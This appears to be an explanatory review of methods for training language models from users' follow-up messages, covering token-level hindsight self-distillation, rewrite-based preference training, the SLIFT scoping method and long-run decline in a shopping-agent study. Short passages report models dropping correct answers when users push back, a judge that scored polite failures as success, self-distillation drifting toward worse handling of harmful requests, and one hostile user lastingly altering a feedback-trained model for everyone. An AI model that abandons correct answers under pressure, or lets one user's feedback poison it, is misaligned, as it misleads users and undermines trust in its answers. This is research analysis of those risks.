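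In the planted-error experiment, the user said "wrong" only when the answer was wrong. Real users sometimes reject correct answers, and a model that always searches for a mistake may introduce one in response. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models became less accurate when a user challenged their answers.

None of these revisions changed the model, so they don't show whether feedback would improve its later answers. When Liu, Zhang and Choi trained small models on the answers revised using complaints, the models generally did better on short questions but worse on long, complex ones. The user's knowledge also matters. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), when simulated customers couldn't see whether an agent had completed their task, 80% of the examples the agent learned from were failures that the customers had thanked it for.

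## Training on what users say next

A language model that fixes its answer when a user objects will usually make the same mistake in the next conversation, because the objection was in the first conversation's text and didn't change the model's weights. To make the correction last, developers have to either store it and show it to the model again, as the writing assistant CIPHER does, or train the model on it. Training usually needs a numerical reward, which users don't provide when they write a message like "I said YES or NO only".

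Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues train directly on such messages in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). Their method measures how the user's follow-up to an answer changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that answer.

### Scoring an answer with hindsight

Suppose a user sends a request *x*, the model answers *y*, and the user replies with a follow-up *o*. The training software adds a note to the original request, telling the model that *o* is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software goes through the old one and compares how likely each token was with the note and without it:

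$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi^{o}(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is one token of the answer. The model assigns it probability π(*y*ᵢ) given the request and the answer so far, and probability π<sup>*o*</sup>(*y*ᵢ) given the follow-up as well. *A*ᵢ is positive if the follow-up makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Training uses *A*ᵢ as Ψ in the policy gradient, with a separate value for each token.

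In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." With made-up probabilities, the signals might be:

| Part of the answer | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 60% | 66% | +0.10 |
| The comma | 70% | 5% | −2.64 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
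| is wet. | 95% for each token | 95% for each token | 0 |

The method assigns most of the blame to the comma because the model could have stopped there instead. It assigns little to the later words because it scores each word given the ones before it, and after a comma some kind of sentence is likely anyway. If stopping were the only alternative to the comma, one training step of the size used in the first email example would cut the comma's probability from 70% to 32%.

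A thumbs-down would give the whole answer a single number, such as −1, and training would apply it to every token. If NO were the only alternative to YES, the same step would lower the probability of YES from 60% to 40%, making the model more likely to answer NO even though the user never objected to YES. With the token-level signal, the probability of YES rises to 62%. The error from the thumbs-down would tend to cancel out only over many ratings, as users approved other answers that begin with YES.

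This method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities, and here the teacher is the same model with the follow-up added to its prompt. Averaged over the answers the model might write, the updates reduce

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_i^{o}\big)$$

where πᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for every possible token at position *i*, πᵢ<sup>*o*</sup> is the teacher's set, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The teacher stays fixed during each update. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 work in much the same way, except that Cursor supplies the hint.

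The benefit depends on what the teacher sees. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a right/wrong reward, a reference solution, and a critic model's comments on each step of an attempt. Models trained with the step-by-step comments scored 16.11 points higher than those trained with the right/wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. The first gap partly reflects a different training algorithm, so the second is the better measure of what step-by-step comments add. They also found that the comments changed the training signal only at the tokens where the reasoning failed. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that telling the teacher only that an attempt failed is often not enough.

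Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the signals on the email were close to zero, so training would have barely changed the model. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. The software doesn't need to sort the messages first, provided the model can distinguish those about its answer from the rest.

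### Modest gains from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Other researchers had selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. The conversations included about 50,000 follow-up messages from users.

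They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as length limits. They also used a set of hard prompts, mostly maths and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
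| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's improvement on IFEval amounts to about six of the test's 541 prompts. Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts, perhaps because a smaller model is less reliable at working out what a follow-up implies about its answer.

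The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy. Copying those answers doesn't explain the models' improvement, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

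Li and colleagues did not reproduce the gains in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, which proposes a rival method. They ran this method on 15,000 examples from a different selection of WildChat feedback. Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval, and a second model also got worse on both. They trained only a small set of weights added to each model, and they may have put less effort into tuning this method than their own. Still, the result suggests that the gains depend on the choice of conversations or the details of training.

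### Learning one user's taste

The same method can adapt a model to a single user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a simulated user who liked them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. After each summary, another model playing the user replied briefly, and training updated Qwen3-4B. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did at least as well as one given the user's preferences in its prompt.

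In another test, the user's preferences changed after 250 interactions, from concise and casual responses to detailed and professional ones, and the model soon adapted. In a third, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each. One was a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question." The model learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

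These users were unusually good teachers because they were instructed to comment only on the preferences in their profile, so they never changed the subject or complained about something else. In the summary tests, the same model played the user and judged the results, and it was instructed to ignore factual correctness. The tests therefore show that the method can quickly teach a model a style, but not that the model's answers stay accurate.

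Li and colleagues measured how much harder real feedback is to use than simulated feedback. They had another model check whether each piece of feedback was about the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97% of tasks, while real feedback did so in 50%.

### Does it maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises a reward that the user has in mind but never states. They first assume that users are more likely to send replies that are worth more to them:

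$$p(o \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(o \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

This resembles the choice model of Jeon and colleagues. They also assume that the model revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees the reply:

$$\pi^{o}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,p(o \mid x, y)$$

The signal for the whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, is then

$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the average reward and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is a normalising term.

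The paper calls these assumptions idealised, but a bigger problem with the argument is that *Z* depends on the answer, so it can cancel the reward. For example, if a good answer is worth 10 to the user whatever they reply, and a bad one is worth −10, their signals are 10 − 10 and −10 + 10, which are both 0.

Taken literally, the second assumption also gives the opposite of the intended result in the YES or NO example. Bayes' rule would treat the complaint as evidence about which answer the user had received, and users are far more likely to send that complaint after "YES, water is wet." than after "YES", so the complaint would make the longer answer more likely. The method works in the example because the model treats the complaint as guidance on what to write. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments rather than this derivation.

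### Rewriting the answer instead

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use follow-ups more conventionally. They have the model rewrite its unsatisfactory answer based on the user's comment, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Each pair of answers comes with a short description of the user, which a model writes from that user's earlier conversations.

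Such comments are common. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| New request later in a conversation | 40.4% |
| First request | 27.1% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewrites and had an AI judge compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, or to 54.9% when the model also had a description of the user. Ten people compared answers from the trained and untrained models and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

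But the model made much of this improvement without the users' comments. When it rewrote its answers without seeing the comments, the same kind of training raised its win rate by 13.8 points to 46.3%, compared with a gain of 19.5 points when it saw them. On AlpacaEval, the comments made almost no difference (35.2 with them and 34.7 without).

The method also relies heavily on a reward model, which discards rewrites that score lower than the original and helps select good examples. In the researchers' comparison, training raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with this filtering and by only 2.5 without it. If the reward model scores polish above corrections, as the AI judges in the planted-error experiment seemed to, it could discard some of the rewrites that users would have valued most.

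A comment that only points to a mistake can still help train a model. Jin and colleagues simulated users who responded to faulty maths solutions with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal, extracting from each reply a rating of how good the action was and a direction for changing it.

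### How far a correction should reach

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that after a user asks for a more formal email, their method makes the model write more formally when that user later needs help with work emails. If the same model serves everyone, it also writes more formally for people who don't want that. Jin and colleagues estimate that 36% of WildChat users prefer concise answers and 50% prefer expansive ones, so a model that learned to give shorter answers from the first group would annoy the second.

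Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, tries to work out the scope of a correction before learning from it. The model first splits the user's message into separate points. It then compares each point *c* with the original request *x*. If *V*(*x*) is the set of all fully valid answers to the request, the valid answers that also satisfy the point are

$$V(x; c) = \{\,y \in V(x) : y \text{ satisfies } c\,\}$$

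Each point then gets one of three labels:

| Label | Definition | Example from the paper | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every valid answer satisfies it: *V*(*x*; *c*) = *V*(*x*) | A factual correction, or a length limit | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| Spec | Only some valid answers satisfy it | An analogy with a kitchen | Teaches the model to consider it in suitable cases |
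| Null | It is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else | A request for a poem | Nothing |

If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that the answer omits the boiling time, the complaint is a Fix, because any complete recipe would include one. "Make it vegan" is a Spec, because a recipe with cheese is also a valid answer to the original request. In the WildChat data, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this standard, only about a fifth of the points justified changing the model's behaviour for everyone.

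SLIFT trains two sets of added weights. The first, called the Generalist, learns from the Fix points by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second, called the Specialist, takes a new request and the Generalist's answer as input, and either keeps the answer or suggests a small change. If it suggests a change, the Generalist revises the answer once.

On WildChat feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval. Ministral3-14B, a larger model, rose from 65.9 to 69.7 on IFEval and from 63.8 to 66.4 on AlpacaEval. Sending both Fix and Spec points to the Generalist lowered Ministral's scores by about two points compared with the full method. Its IFEval score fell much further, to 57.6, when the Specialist learned only from examples that needed a change. That is well below the untrained model's score, so the Specialist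 also had to learn when to leave an answer alone.

The labels are uncertain, as a separate model agreed with 83 to 85% of the labels given to real feedback. The Specialist also sees only the request and the answer, not who the user is. It can learn that some kinds of email work better with bullet points, but not that a particular user writes "Hi Jana" to one client and "Dear" to everyone else. Learning that would require a memory of the user, such as the descriptions Jin and colleagues use.

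A correction can also be applied too broadly within a single subject. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of cancer trials. When an expert corrects a value the system has worked out, the system turns the correction into a small program and reuses it for similar questions. The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The corrections also helped with trials that were not involved in them.

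But on 17 questions about drugs that block blood vessel growth, the score fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system had reused a rule from a neighbouring type of question. This failure was not visible in the average over all the questions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each rule before the system uses it. That is practical for their system, which had only 24 new programs to review, but not for changes spread across a model's weights.

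### Mistaken and hostile users

Suppose a model correctly tells a user that a contract requires 30 days' notice, and the user replies that it doesn't. If the model defers to the user, the probability it assigns to "30" might fall from 90% to 30%, a signal of −1.10. If it has good grounds for its answer, the probability might fall only to 85%, a signal of −0.06. Self-distillation thus protects against wrong corrections only to the extent that the model resists them.

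That resistance can be weak. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22 to 32% of their correct answers but fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, complaints do more harm than good once roughly one in six to one in five is mistaken. These models changed their answers only within a conversation, but a teacher that abandons correct answers this easily would pass the errors on to the model it trains.

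In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), simulated users with harmless personalities praised a model's initial refusals, but repeated self-distillation on their messages made the model progressively worse on two tests of how it handles harmful requests. Screening each message for bad intentions would not have prevented this.

Some users have bad intentions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access could lastingly change what a feedback-trained model told everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the note that shows the model the user's follow-up, so that the model could give less weight to some requests, but they didn't test this.

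### Improvements that fade

Most of these studies measured a model after one or a few rounds of training, but Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* followed small models for up to a year. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 simulated shopping tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The method therefore used each user's reaction to decide whether the model should learn from the whole attempt, without any token-level signal.

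When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work after hearing the user's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, but had fallen to 15 by day 14 and to 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the users' reactions, and froze it so that training couldn't change it. An early version scored politeness as approval. For example, it gave its top score when a user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, though the shopping model had bought nothing. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night, when they had few other examples.

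A later version first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. It misread only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. One of its five runs still collapsed after a single bad example. The other four did well at first and then declined:

| | Day 14 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs that learned from users' reactions | 53–60 | 36–44 | 9–22 |
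| Average of runs that learned from true outcomes | 63 | – | 62 |

This version would have looked like a success in a two-week test. Failed attempts made up only 2 to 10% of what these four runs learned from, so bad examples don't easily explain the decline. The runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for runs that used true outcomes. That might explain the decline, but in an earlier experiment, runs with even fewer examples kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp doesn't know the cause and suggests limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two examples a day to see whether it declines too.

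The shopping task was also very narrow. The models learned little besides completing a purchase, and when they collapsed, they stopped buying. Larger models trained on more varied tasks might be less likely to collapse. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model kept its earlier preferences through 1,500 interactions, about as many as a shopping model would have had in 50 days. But unlike the shopping models, it received a usable comment almost every time.

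Even accurate feedback can make a model worse at tasks it doesn't practise. Kongsilp also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks, using only conversations that had truly succeeded. About three-quarters of these came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. After 30 days, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised.
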